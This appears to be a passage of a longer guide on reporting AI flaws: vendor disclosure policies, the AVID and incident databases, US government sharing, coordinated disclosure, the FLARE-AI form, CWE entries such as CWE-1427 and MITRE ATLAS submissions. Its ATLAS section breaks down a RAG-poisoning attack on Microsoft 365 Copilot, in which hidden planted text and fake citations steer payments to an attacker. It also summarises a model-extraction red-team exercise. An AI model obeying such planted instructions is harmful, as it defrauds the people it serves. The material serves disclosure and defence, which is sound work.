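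No channel for reporting flaws could be found at 96 companies (36%), not even an email address. The search may have missed a few channels, but someone with a flaw to report would probably have had the same trouble. Another 40% of companies paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest offered little more than a contact.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws or AI products in their policies. Two-thirds of those policies promised some legal protection to researchers acting in good faith, compared with 18% of the policies that didn't mention AI. Model suppliers were more likely to address AI (48%) than other vendors (17%). This is a problem for someone who finds a flaw in an application built on another company's model, because the application's vendor may not say whose model it uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that such vendors forward reports or name their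 suppliers.

The percentages for individual flaws are easy to misread. Piao and colleagues give 71% for prompt injection, 80% for adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) and 90% for model extraction (copying a model by querying it). These are shares of the few policies that mention each flaw:

| Flaw | Policies that mention it | Policies that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 9 |
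| Model extraction | 10 | 9 |
| Adversarial examples | 5 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 |
| Data leakage | 6 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 |

Ten of the 264 companies, or less than 4%, say they accept reports of prompt injection. The share that would accept one in practice is probably higher, since 115 companies have policies or contacts that neither welcome nor exclude AI flaws. One of them, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection flaw. The counts are also too small to reliably distinguish, for example, 80% from 90%.

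Piao and colleagues also traced changes to the policies back to 2018 and compared them with research papers and with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The policies generally came later. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of it until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection. These delays in policy wording are weaker evidence of how vendors handled the reports they got, because a company can accept a flaw under its general terms, or fix it after internal testing, without changing its policy.

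The subject matter differs too. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The gap is probably real, though the Incident Database relies heavily on news coverage and likely misses security failures that companies fixed quietly.

### The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, an American non-profit, runs AVID, which accepts reports of flaws in any developer's system. This makes AVID a good place to record a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

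AVID's *Database* has two kinds of record. A report documents one occurrence of a failure, with evidence. A vulnerability is a recurring failure mode and can have several reports attached. A recurring failure mode is closer to what CWE calls a weakness, although AVID compared its vulnerabilities to CVE records when it launched the database.

AVID began with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. Krawczyk and colleagues later counted 40 vulnerabilities (13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023) and 10 reports. Most of the growth since then has been in reports. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced 277 new reports in 2026 and a narrower focus on general-purpose AI. AVID has stopped adding vulnerabilities for now because the field hasn't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

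The 277 reports represent fewer than 277 separate discoveries. The first 58 restate existing CVE records. The next 66 are jailbreaks and prompt injections, many of which work against several models. They are followed by at least 51 results from garak, an automated scanner, all for the model Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, with a separate report for each test. The jailbreaks are the most useful addition because CVE mostly leaves them out.

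AVID grades reports by their evidence. An "issue" is based on one or a few examples, and an "advisory" is based on a qualitative assessment of several incidents. A "measurement" needs data and a metric, and becomes a "detection" if the result passes a critical threshold or a statistical test. Someone with a single successful jailbreak can submit it as an issue, but running it repeatedly against several models would make a stronger record.

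Almost all of AVID's early contributors found its long submission form a nuisance. AVID now offers a tool that drafts a report from a URL, so a researcher who has already written a blog post has little left to do. According to AVID's older documentation, curators check a submission before it enters the database.

The developer should still hear about a problem first. Cattell and Ghosh pointed out in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) that neither AVID nor the AI Incident Database had a procedure for coordinated disclosure or a way for the vendor to reply.

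### Incident databases and MITRE's form

The AI Incident Database suits cases in which someone was harmed or nearly harmed. An entry has a title, a description, an approximate date, the system involved, the organisation alleged to have deployed it and the people affected. Editors review each incident by hand. The database relies heavily on news reports, so a person with only private evidence will probably need to publish an account or interest a journalist.

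The database is still growing. Krawczyk and colleagues give a total of 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026, while Piao and colleagues extracted 1,130 incidents for the period to the end of 2024. The database has optional fields for the type of harm and the technical cause, but these are empty in most entries. A finder who knows the cause should include it in the description.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, designed a common framework of 29 fields for reporting AI incidents. Some governments, including the Dutch government, use it internally, but it has no open form, so individuals can't file reports through it.

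MITRE's incident form is mainly for attacks and accepts reports about any company's system. It has 53 fields, more than any other form in the comparison, and 15 are compulsory. MITRE can share reports with other organisations, but the form offers no way to publish them. Anyone who also wants a public record would have to submit the event to the AI Incident Database or propose it to ATLAS as a case study.

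### Sharing with the US government

In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities (CISA, 2025). *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) describes the playbook's checklist, which covers the problem, how the reporter detected it, and which systems and users it affects. Reporters email CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership of federal, international and industry bodies. This route probably suits an organisation under attack better than a researcher with a new jailbreak.

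President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan also called on the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber office to create an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Companies in other industries already use such centres to exchange warnings about threats. In February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA said that talks were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). No announcement of its opening has come to light since, so someone who finds a flaw can't assume the centre is available.

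Two other projects are easy to confuse with the federal AI-ISAC plan. One is a body that also calls itself AI-ISAC, which announced its launch in October 2025 (AI-ISAC, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025) and appears to have no connection with that plan. The other is Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that the White House launched in July 2026 (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026). According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it handles software vulnerabilities that AI tools discover and discloses them through CERT/CC's coordination platform, so a jailbreak would fall outside its scope.

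US rules may change soon. On 12 November 2026, a presidential task force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA (*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). A 2015 law that protects companies when they monitor for threats and share what they find is due to expire in December.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and Ghosh proposed a formal procedure for flaws that don't fit CVE. They start from the fact that people expect a machine-learning model to make some mistakes. The developer of a spam filter learns very little from one spam message in an inbox, but an easy method of getting any message past the filter is a flaw worth reporting. Between these extremes, whether something counts as a flaw depends on how often it happens and on what the developer built the model to do.

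The developer would therefore publish a model card, a document describing the system, with statements of intent and scope. Intent covers the system's purpose and, where possible, measurable targets, such as a false positive rate of 0.001 for a malware detector. Scope lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within the next year. A report would then go through these steps:

1. The finder submits sample inputs and the outputs that the system should not have produced.
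2. The developer checks that the samples support the claim.
3. The developer decides whether the behaviour is within scope and contrary to the stated intent. It can also reject the report on statistical grounds, for example because the finder chose unrepresentative samples.
4. After a rejection, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the developer's confidential data.

Software would automatically rerun the samples to verify the report, and again from time to time in case the flaw returns in a later version of the model.

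The panel is the best part of the proposal, because a developer is sometimes the only party able to check a claim about its model and shouldn't also make the final decision. But the panel would judge reports against the model card, which the developer writes. If a company's card put jailbreaks out of scope, the company could reject every jailbreak report, and an appeal would fail. Cattell and Ghosh acknowledge that model cards vary widely and that many models have no public card, and they call for standards. Those standards would need to set a minimum scope, or the least careful companies could write the narrowest cards.

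Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON 32 security conference, tested much of this procedure. Participants received model cards stating intent and scope, filed reports through a dedicated platform and had an independent panel to settle disputes. Longpre and colleagues cite the event as proof that the procedure is feasible. It provides less evidence that a company would accept rulings against its own commercial product.

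### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an online form that turns one submission into a report for many recipients. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers "yes" to the last question, the form stops the submission and directs them to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions follow.

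A reporter must fill in six fields: the reporter's identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. A reporter can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw and plans for publication. Developers and coordinators said they need to know about publication plans to set priorities, but of the 12 existing schemes, only those of CERT/CC and Google asked about them.

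A sample report describes how an attacker could copy the final layer of two OpenAI models through the company's API. It gives the method, the access required and the type of harm, and states that the reporter intends to publish within 30 days.

When the reporter names the affected models, FLARE-AI suggests their developers as recipients, along with suitable coordinators and databases. The reporter chooses among them, and the software sends each a machine-readable copy of the report through an API or an official email address. It can also convert the report to formats compatible with CVE, AVID and CERT/CC. Reporters can instead download the file and send it themselves, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

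Sending a report to many recipients makes an unfixed flaw harder to keep secret. The design gives incident databases only public information and reserves the technical details for developers. Even so, a careful reporter would notify the affected developers first and the databases after the embargo ends.

The evidence so far concerns the form's design. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The security researchers among them tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for the model. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, a question the paper leaves to future research. Several organisations have committed to receiving its reports, but this does not commit them to acting on those reports.

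### A separate system or a wider CVE

Extending CVE would avoid the need for new institutions. Security tools already read CVE identifiers, hundreds of organisations assign them, and a supplier that rejects a public flaw faces a deadline and a second opinion. AVID has none of this authority, which is partly why it is still waiting for others to define an AI vulnerability. The vendor study also gives some support to the CVE approach, since AI flaws were accepted 91% of the time where policies defined them by the security goal they violated, however new the attack method.

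Administrators use CVE records to decide what to patch. If a jailbreak works on ten companies' models, a single record would have no useful version number, and ten records would repeat one another. Bias is even harder to record, because somebody has to measure how often it occurs and compare the result with what the developer promised. The organizations that assign CVE IDs (CNAs) have little experience with either task. Accepting such cases would give administrators thousands of records that they can't act on.

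Flaw reports are best sorted by what their readers can do about the flaw. Users can replace a flawed release of a downloadable model, so such a flaw belongs in CVE. A jailbreak that affects many models, or a pattern of harmful answers, belongs in a separate database. People who find flaws often can't tell at first which kind they have, and a common form such as FLARE-AI would let them report a flaw without choosing between databases.

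AVID is the obvious candidate for the separate database, but it would have to start naming recurring failures again. Two researchers who find the same jailbreak now get two report numbers and no shared name for the underlying problem. AVID is waiting for an agreed definition, which could take years. Until then, it could use a provisional one and follow the CVE Program's rule of assigning a number when in doubt.

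## Proposing a new weakness type to CWE

AVID has stopped naming recurring failures for now, but anyone can still propose a new weakness type to CWE with a short web form. Publication can take more than a year. The proposer has to identify the mistake that makes an attack possible, which is often harder than describing the attack.

### From web form to published entry

According to MITRE's *Contribute Weakness Content to CWE*, a first proposal needs contact details, a description, references and related CWE entries. MITRE confirms receipt and puts the proposal in its CWE team's queue. After internal processing, the team adds it to the Content Development Repository on GitHub, where outside partners can follow and comment on it. Contributors get access by emailing MITRE their GitHub username. MITRE gives no deadline for any of these steps.

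When MITRE introduced the short form, it explained that people had been spending a long time on a full template, only to learn that the entry already existed or that they had described an attack rather than a weakness. Submitters now fill in the full template after the team has approved their idea for development. The table shows the main fields in MITRE's *CWE Detailed Content Submission Form* alongside the content of CWE-1427, the entry for the weakness that prompt injection exploits.

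| Field | What MITRE wants | What CWE-1427 contains |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The intended behaviour, the mistake and, if relevant, the resource and technology | Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting |
| Summary | One or two sentences on the mistake | Prompts that leave a model unable to tell users' input from the developer's directives |
| Mode of introduction | The stage at which the mistake arises | Design, implementation, configuration, integration or bundling |
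| Mitigations | Measures, each with the stage where it applies | Cleaning input, marking it off from the developer's text, monitoring output |
| Consequences | The security property harmed and the technical effect | Varies with what the model is connected to; can include running code |
| Platforms | Languages, operating systems, architectures and technologies | AI, with any language or system |
| Demonstrative example | Flawed and corrected code | A program that puts unchecked CWE numbers into a prompt |
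| Observed examples (recommended) | Real CVE records | Four, including a database library in which an injected prompt could run Python code |
| Parent entry (recommended) | A broader weakness | CWE-77, command injection |

MITRE advises contributors not to put much work into the code examples until its team has accepted the general idea. The submission form's terms date from February 2022. The form's list of technologies includes web servers and many chip components but not AI, so someone proposing an AI weakness would have to choose "Other".

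Contributors give MITRE a permanent, irrevocable licence to use and adapt their text. The licence is non-exclusive, so they can still publish the same material as a paper or blog post.

AI proposals also go to the CWE AI Working Group, which reviews them through the GitHub repository, according to the network equipment maker Cisco. MITRE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)* describes the group's task as finding and filling gaps in CWE's coverage of AI. The CVE Program has a separate AI Working Group, which deals with identifiers for individual flaws. Anyone can ask to join the CWE group by email. Joining is probably worthwhile for a contributor with a proposal under review, because members discuss the wording in their meetings.

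MITRE's staff keep editing an entry after publication. They promise to try to contact the submitter before making a significant change. If a change would alter the entry's meaning, they deprecate the entry and create a new one, so that older references to the original entry's number still make sense.

### What gets a proposal rejected or merged

Contributors often mistakenly propose an attack instead of a weakness. "Prompt injection" describes what an attacker does, whereas a CWE entry should describe the developer's mistake. For the same reason, MITRE tells contributors on its form to replace "SQL Injection" with "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command". CWE-1427 lists "prompt injection" only as an alternate, "attack-oriented" term. If a contributor can describe the attack in detail but can't say what the developer should have done differently, the finding is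 probably better suited to ATLAS.

Duplicates are easy to create because an AI flaw may already have an entry under an older name. For example, CWE lists "excessive agency", a common term for giving an AI agent more power than it needs, as another name for CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges. MITRE asks contributors to email a name and short description before completing the detailed form so that it can warn them about existing entries and work in progress.

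Indirect prompt injection is a harder case. MITRE's notes on CWE-1427 suggest that it may need a different entry, which seems to leave room for a new one. But CWE-349, the second label that VulDB gave the DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw, may already cover it, and a proposer would have to explain what that entry misses. One argument might be that the agent follows commands in a retrieved document, which is worse than merely treating its contents as true.

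A proposal can also be too broad. CWE describes weaknesses along five dimensions: behaviour, property, technology, language and resource. A "Class" entry typically specifies one or two of them, a "Base" entry two or three, and a "Variant" three to five. MITRE generally prefers proposals at the Base level. CWE-1427 fits that level because it specifies a behaviour (failing to neutralise), a resource (input) and a technology (language model prompts). "AI systems produce unsafe output" would be too broad because it doesn't identify a mistake a developer could look for.

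Being specific to AI does not by itself disqualify a proposal. MITRE's *Major Discussion Points for CWE Content* acknowledges that a fairly large group of entries already concern a single technology. MITRE does not necessarily reject proposals that depart from its guidelines, but it may rewrite them heavily or give them a lower priority. It can also combine several proposals into one entry, as it did with CWE-1427.

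### The history of CWE-1427

A GitHub user called Manjesh24 submitted a proposal covering prompt injection on 27 March 2023, according to GCVE, and another, JosephTLucas, submitted one on 22 August. Neither led directly to an entry. Max Rattray of Praetorian made a further submission on 21 June 2024. In July, MITRE added an example of prompt injection to the existing entry for command injection, CWE-77, as it told its mailing list. The AI Working Group contributed to the new entry, CWE-1427, on 13 September, according to the entry's history, and MITRE released it in CWE version 4.16 on 19 November.

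CWE's first separate entry for prompt injection therefore appeared 603 days (almost 20 months) after the first submission, 455 days after the second and 151 days after Rattray's. MITRE used only portions of the 2023 submissions, so the 603 days don't measure how long a finished draft waited.

MITRE credits Rattray as the submitter, along with his employer. It credits the working group, without naming its members, for feedback on many elements "in multiple working meetings". It lists the two GitHub users as contributors whose submissions it partly included. Their credit was missing from MITRE's page in January 2026 and from the version 4.20 data published by GCVE, which dates from April. It was probably added with version 5.0 in October, nearly two years after the entry itself.

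Two other AI entries began at about the same time, and their delays were very different.

| Entry | Submitter | Submitted | Released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1426, poor validation of AI output | AI Working Group | 2 July 2024 | 16 July 2024 | 14 days |
| CWE-1427, prompt injection | Max Rattray, Praetorian, after two earlier submitters | 21 June 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 151 days |
| CWE-1434, insecure model settings | Lily Wong, MITRE | 28 June 2024 | 9 September 2025 | 438 days |

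MITRE's *CWE-1434* covers settings that make a model's output too unreliable. Its example is a coding assistant whose "temperature", a setting for randomness, is too high. The assistant becomes more likely to recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under a name it tends to invent. A subgroup of the AI Working Group met regularly from February to August 2025 to develop the entry. Three cases are too few to predict how long a proposal will take, but Wong's wait suggests working at MITRE doesn't guarantee a quick result.

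### Why MITRE discourages the use of CWE-1426

CWE-1426 was the fastest of the three entries and the least usable. It describes a product that relies on a generative model but doesn't adequately check that the model's output complies with the product's security, content or privacy policy. In one observed example, a graphical interface for ChatGPT checked users' input but not the model's output, which allowed malicious scripts to run in a web page.

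MITRE discourages "mapping" to this entry, which means using it as the weakness type in a CVE record. MITRE explains in *CWE-1426* that the entry may change substantially as researchers learn more and that people often misinterpret it. They may use it for any problem with a model's output, although it covers only validation. MITRE tells them to look for a better-known mistake first. If a program passes a model's output straight to something that executes code, the right label is CWE-94, code injection. If the program failed to encode the output, CWE-116 fits better.

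The warning was apparently there from the start, since the page still listed no modifications in April 2025. The working group's leaders, CWE's project and technical leads and many members had decided to publish quickly and add to the entry later. As a result, people had a name for the problem but weren't supposed to use it in CVE records.

Some vendors have used it anyway. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three such records, one from Microsoft and two from Mattermost, which makes a workplace chat program. One of the Mattermost records shows the misunderstanding that MITRE was worried about. The company's AI agents plugin failed to enforce access permissions, so users could find out when others had read a channel. Nothing in the description involves checking a model's output, and CWE-862, Missing Authorization, looks like a better match.

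MITRE's own advice could also mislead. In April 2025 the CWE-1426 page still recommended CWE-77 for most cases of prompt injection and didn't suggest the narrower CWE-1427, which had been available for almost five months. When one entry changes, someone has to update the guidance in related entries too. Contributors can help by submitting a modification, which requires only contact details, the entry's number and the proposed change.

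### Why CWE has so few AI entries

Version 4.20, released on 30 April 2026, was the first to bring AI-related weaknesses together in one "view", a selection of entries for a particular purpose. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then on the list, or 1.8%. Only four of them appear in MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*:

- CWE-1039: failing to detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to fool an automated recognition system.
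- CWE-1426: failing to validate a generative model's output.
- CWE-1427: failing to neutralise input used in prompts.
- CWE-1434: insecure settings for a generative model.

The other 13 are ordinary software mistakes that also occur in AI products, such as the deserialization mistake behind malicious model files. MITRE also puts CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 in the general group, even though the group's description refers to mistakes that are common in products without AI, which can't be true of a mistake in writing prompts for a language model.

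MITRE says in a note to CWE version 4.20 that it is still hard to distinguish common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses, despite many discussions in the working group. Research has concentrated on attacks and on how AI systems are built. There may also be too few detailed real cases to reveal a pattern, according to the CWE-1426 page. When CWE-1434 was published, no CVE record was a clear example of it, and MITRE suspects that reports describe the damage without tracing it to the model's settings.

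A good reason to keep the CWE list short is that separate AI entries would split similar flaws between two labels. If a model's output reaches a database unchecked, for example, the repair is much the same as it would be for text from a person. MITRE notes that many reported prompt injection flaws are like this. The same reasoning doesn't apply to flaws that arise in training, for which older entries offer developers little help. MITRE doesn't exclude these flaws in principle, because it defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or data.

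A set of well-analysed cases is therefore often the most useful contribution. A researcher who has broken five agents could compare their code, identify the decision that made each attack possible and show that changing it stops the attack. This would supply the evidence that MITRE's editors say is missing and test whether the five flaws share one cause.

### What changed in version 5.0

MITRE released CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026 with a new data format. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) describes several changes that affect AI entries. Editors can now label a mistake, mitigation or detection method with an AI-specific stage of development. In CWE-1427, poor training was previously listed only under "Implementation" and is now also listed under "AI: Training". CWE-1434 has a mitigation for the fine-tuning stage, when developers train an existing model further. These labels help a company that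 only writes prompts tell which advice it can act on and which is for the model's developer.

Editors can also mark entries that overlap and record which dimensions distinguish two related entries. Both features could help with AI weaknesses that resemble older ones. Tools that need the old format can use version 4.21, released in parallel, but some of the new information may appear there only as notes or in reduced form.

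A CWE entry can now have several submissions, each with more than one name. CWE-1427 still has Rattray as its only submitter and lists the two earlier proposers as contributors under their GitHub usernames. Anyone who wants credit under their real name, or for an employer, should give the name or names exactly as they want them to appear.

Version 5.0 also added 16 weaknesses. MITRE published a separate notice about one of them, CWE-1461, which concerns differences between a chip design's simulated behaviour and its actual implementation. In the notice, MITRE thanks 26 members of a working group by name and says that AI helped with parts of the drafting. It is unclear whether any of the other 15 concern AI, so a contributor should check MITRE's report of changes between versions 4.20 and 5.0 before claiming that the list has a gap.

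In September 2026 MITRE also announced a Cross-Domain Special Interest Group covering software, hardware and AI, meant to unify earlier single-field groups. Core members will meet for an hour each month, with quarterly workshops for the wider community. MITRE still listed the AI Working Group separately that month, so new contributors may need to ask which group will handle their proposal.

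## Adding a technique or case study to MITRE ATLAS

If CWE rejects a proposal because it describes an attack, the proposal may still belong in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, MITRE began building the catalogue with Microsoft and other contributors in 2020, under the name Adversarial ML Threat Matrix.

A contributor can propose a new technique or submit a case study of an attack that used existing ones. A case study is usually the better choice. ATLAS listed about 170 techniques and sub-techniques by May 2026, so a new example of an existing technique is easier to find than a new technique.

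### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS takes its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting in or stealing data. Each tactic has techniques for achieving that goal, some of them divided into narrower sub-techniques. For example, the technique AI Agent Context Poisoning covers attempts to tamper with the material an agent's language model works from. Its sub-technique Memory covers tampering that carries over into later chats, and Thread covers instructions that last for the rest of one chat.

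A mitigation is a measure against particular techniques. A case study tells the story of one attack as a sequence of techniques.

Fourteen of the 16 tactics in ATLAS come from ATT&CK. ATLAS adds AI Model Access, which covers the access an attacker gets to the model, from sending it queries to having its weights. It also adds AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a copy of the model to practise attacks on.

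MITRE publishes the whole catalogue as one machine-readable text file, ATLAS.yaml. According to MITRE's *atlas-data* (2021), the file begins with the catalogue's name and version number. The matrix comes next, with its lists of tactics, techniques and mitigations, followed by a separate list of case studies. MITRE also publishes the data in STIX, a common format for exchanging information about threats, so that security tools can import it.

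Techniques have identifiers, such as AML.T0096 for AI Service API. These matter because names change. In September 2025, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation, according to its *Updates* (2025). Reports that cite ATLAS should therefore give the identifier and the release along with the name.

### From a Copilot attack to a case study

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, found a way for an outsider to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, against its users. Like many such products, Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): it searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's prompt.

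The attacker needs only a way to get text into the data Copilot searches, not an account at the target company. An employee later asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details. The planted text makes Copilot reply with the attacker's account number and cite a legitimate-looking file, and the employee sends the money there. The theft is a scenario, and Zenity doesn't name a real victim.

In October 2024, Zenity launched the GenAI Attacks Matrix, an open catalogue of such methods built on top of ATLAS. About five months later, Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*, dated 20 March 2025, announced that its work with MITRE had added eight techniques and four sub-techniques to ATLAS. The Copilot attack had also become a case study, "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider". It is unknown how much of those five months MITRE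 spent on the case.

Here are the eight techniques, with the part each plays in an attack of this kind.

| What the attacker does | New technique in ATLAS |
|---|---|
| Finds out which data sources the assistant searches | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets |
| Learns the markers and keywords that have a special meaning for the model | Discover LLM System Information |
| Writes and tests instructions that get past the model's defences | LLM Prompt Crafting |
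| Writes text that a likely question will bring up | Retrieval Content Crafting |
| Gets the text into the data that the assistant searches | RAG Poisoning |
| Makes part of the text look like a separate document | False RAG Entry Injection |
| Hides the text from people, for example by matching it to the background colour | LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| Makes the false answer look trustworthy, for example with a citation | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation |

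Zenity and MITRE broke the attack into steps, which gave defenders several places to stop it. For example, a company could strip hidden text from incoming documents or make employees confirm bank details by phone. Most of the attack's steps would also work against other assistants that search documents. Describing the attack only as "prompt injection" would have added little, since that method was already well known.

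ATLAS arguably divides techniques too finely in places. Retrieval Content Crafting and RAG Poisoning are two parts of the same act, and LLM Prompt Crafting fits almost any attack on a language model, so two analysts could easily label the same incident differently. If a proposed step would never need its own defence, contributors should leave it inside an existing technique.

### What counts as evidence

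ATLAS accepts demonstrations, so the Copilot attack didn't have to cause a financial loss to qualify. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a batch of new case studies as coming from real attacks or realistic red-team exercises, in which testers imitate attackers. CyberDefenders gives an example from 2020, when Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The testers queried the model enough to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled badly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

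Research results also qualify for inclusion. An early description in MITRE's *ATLAS* included academic work on what is possible in its list of the catalogue's sources. Readers couldn't easily tell a laboratory result from a method that criminals were using, so MITRE added a "maturity" field to each technique in version 5.0.0, released in September 2025. The field has three levels, and ATT&CK would accept only techniques at the third.

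| Maturity in ATLAS | Evidence | Eligible for ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in research | No |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system | No |
| Realized | An attacker used it in a real incident | Yes, but MITRE may still decline it |

MITRE's *Contribute* sets out the rules for contributing to ATT&CK. MITRE doesn't add hypothetical techniques, methods that have only worked in a laboratory, or methods that only red teams have used. It favours common behaviour with clear public references. It can't promise to include or answer every contribution. It updates the content about every six months.

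These rules suit ATT&CK because ordinary break-ins are common and well documented. If MITRE also listed everything that might work, defenders would find it harder to see what attackers actually do. Well-documented attacks on AI systems are much rarer. Under ATT&CK's rules, MITRE would have had to leave out the Copilot techniques until someone used them in a real attack and a victim or investigator published the details. The maturity field is a good compromise because a cautious reader can look only at Realized techniques, while someone designing a new product can look at all of them.

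The levels record the best evidence that a technique has worked, but not how often it works or how much damage it does. One known case would be enough for Realized. A technique can stay at Demonstrated for years because the companies it has hurt don't disclose the attacks.

A well-documented real attack may be worth more to ATLAS than a new technique because it could justify moving several existing techniques up to Realized. A working demonstration could also justify raising the level of a technique so far supported only by a paper. An attack that exists only as an idea doesn't meet even the lowest level.

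Some findings could go to both ATLAS and ATT&CK. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, which includes new techniques that focus on AI or that AI makes possible, and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government systems. ATLAS has also been moving towards covering attackers' use of AI, and the expansion plans in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) include malicious use of AI as well as attacks on AI systems. Anyone with evidence of a real attack should therefore search both catalogues and perhaps submit the evidence to both.

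### Making a submission

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes separate routes on the ATLAS website for proposing techniques, mitigations, case studies and broader changes. A contributor can also upload a case study as a file. The website checks the file against a schema, which defines the fields a case study must have and the kind of value each can hold. If anything is missing or in the wrong form, the website lists the errors.

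MITRE publishes the schema alongside the data, so contributors can run the same check before uploading. The check shows only that the file is complete and correctly laid out. MITRE's staff judge whether the attack happened as described and whether the contributor chose the right techniques.

Most of the work in writing a case study is setting out the sequence of steps. For each step, a contributor needs the technique's identifier, a sentence or two on what the attacker did, and a source. The contributor should also make clear whether the event was a real attack or an exercise, and which product it involved. An existing case study in ATLAS.yaml is a good template.

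A new technique needs a stronger argument. MITRE's instructions for ATT&CK are a useful checklist: a brief description of the behaviour, references, the closest existing entries and an explanation of what is different. MITRE also asks ATT&CK contributors to say which entries they checked, and it uses many contributions to improve existing entries instead of creating new ones, so ATLAS contributors should expect the same.

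The GitLab flaw, for example, doesn't need a new technique, because ATLAS already lists planting text for an agent to read as LLM Prompt Injection, and getting the agent to run commands looks like AI Agent Tool Invocation. The flaw could become a case study, but someone would have to demonstrate the attack step by step on an unpatched copy of GitLab. The public record is too vague to reproduce the attack from, so GitLab would be best placed to write the case study.

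Anyone can also raise an issue or propose a change to the files through a public GitHub repository. MITRE uses scripts to generate ATLAS.yaml from separate data files, so changes should go into those files. Automated tests then check the data. The repository had only four open issues at the start of April 2026, which suggests that most proposals arrive some other way.

MITRE has accepted at least one outside proposal for ATLAS. Its notes for September 2025 mention a new case study "from a user submission", without naming the user. MITRE doesn't appear to publish how many proposals it receives, how many it accepts or how long a decision takes. ATT&CK's warning that some contributors will get no reply probably applies to ATLAS too.

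### Monthly releases and rapid reports

MITRE now publishes accepted entries without a long wait. It updated ATLAS only three times in 2024, in January, March and October, but Cunningham and Dotter report that it has since moved to monthly releases, a much faster schedule than ATT&CK's.

The catalogue has grown quickly over the same period.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
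|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0, June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not listed | 13 |
| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 2026.05, May 2026 | 16 | About 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

The 2021 figures come from MITRE's (2021) release notes, and the 2025 figures from its later updates page. CyberDefenders counted the techniques and case studies in the May 2026 release, and EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals, gives the number of mitigations. At one release a month, there should be several newer versions by now, so a contributor needs to search the current file before claiming something is missing.

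ATLAS gained 24 case studies in the eight months to May 2026, compared with 20 in the previous four years. Much of the growth in techniques came early in that period. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives a total of 84 techniques in November 2025, up 18 in about two months. These numbers depend partly on how many people MITRE had working on the catalogue, who was paying them and how finely they divided each attack, so they are not a reliable measure of how fast attacks are increasing.

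Even a monthly release can be slow when a new product spreads within weeks. On 9 February 2026 MITRE (2026) published a short investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can carry out tasks on its users' computers without constant supervision. The ATLAS team took incidents that the security community had reported, matched them to techniques and identified mitigations. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw attacks* (2026) counts four attack cases and seven new techniques in the investigation.

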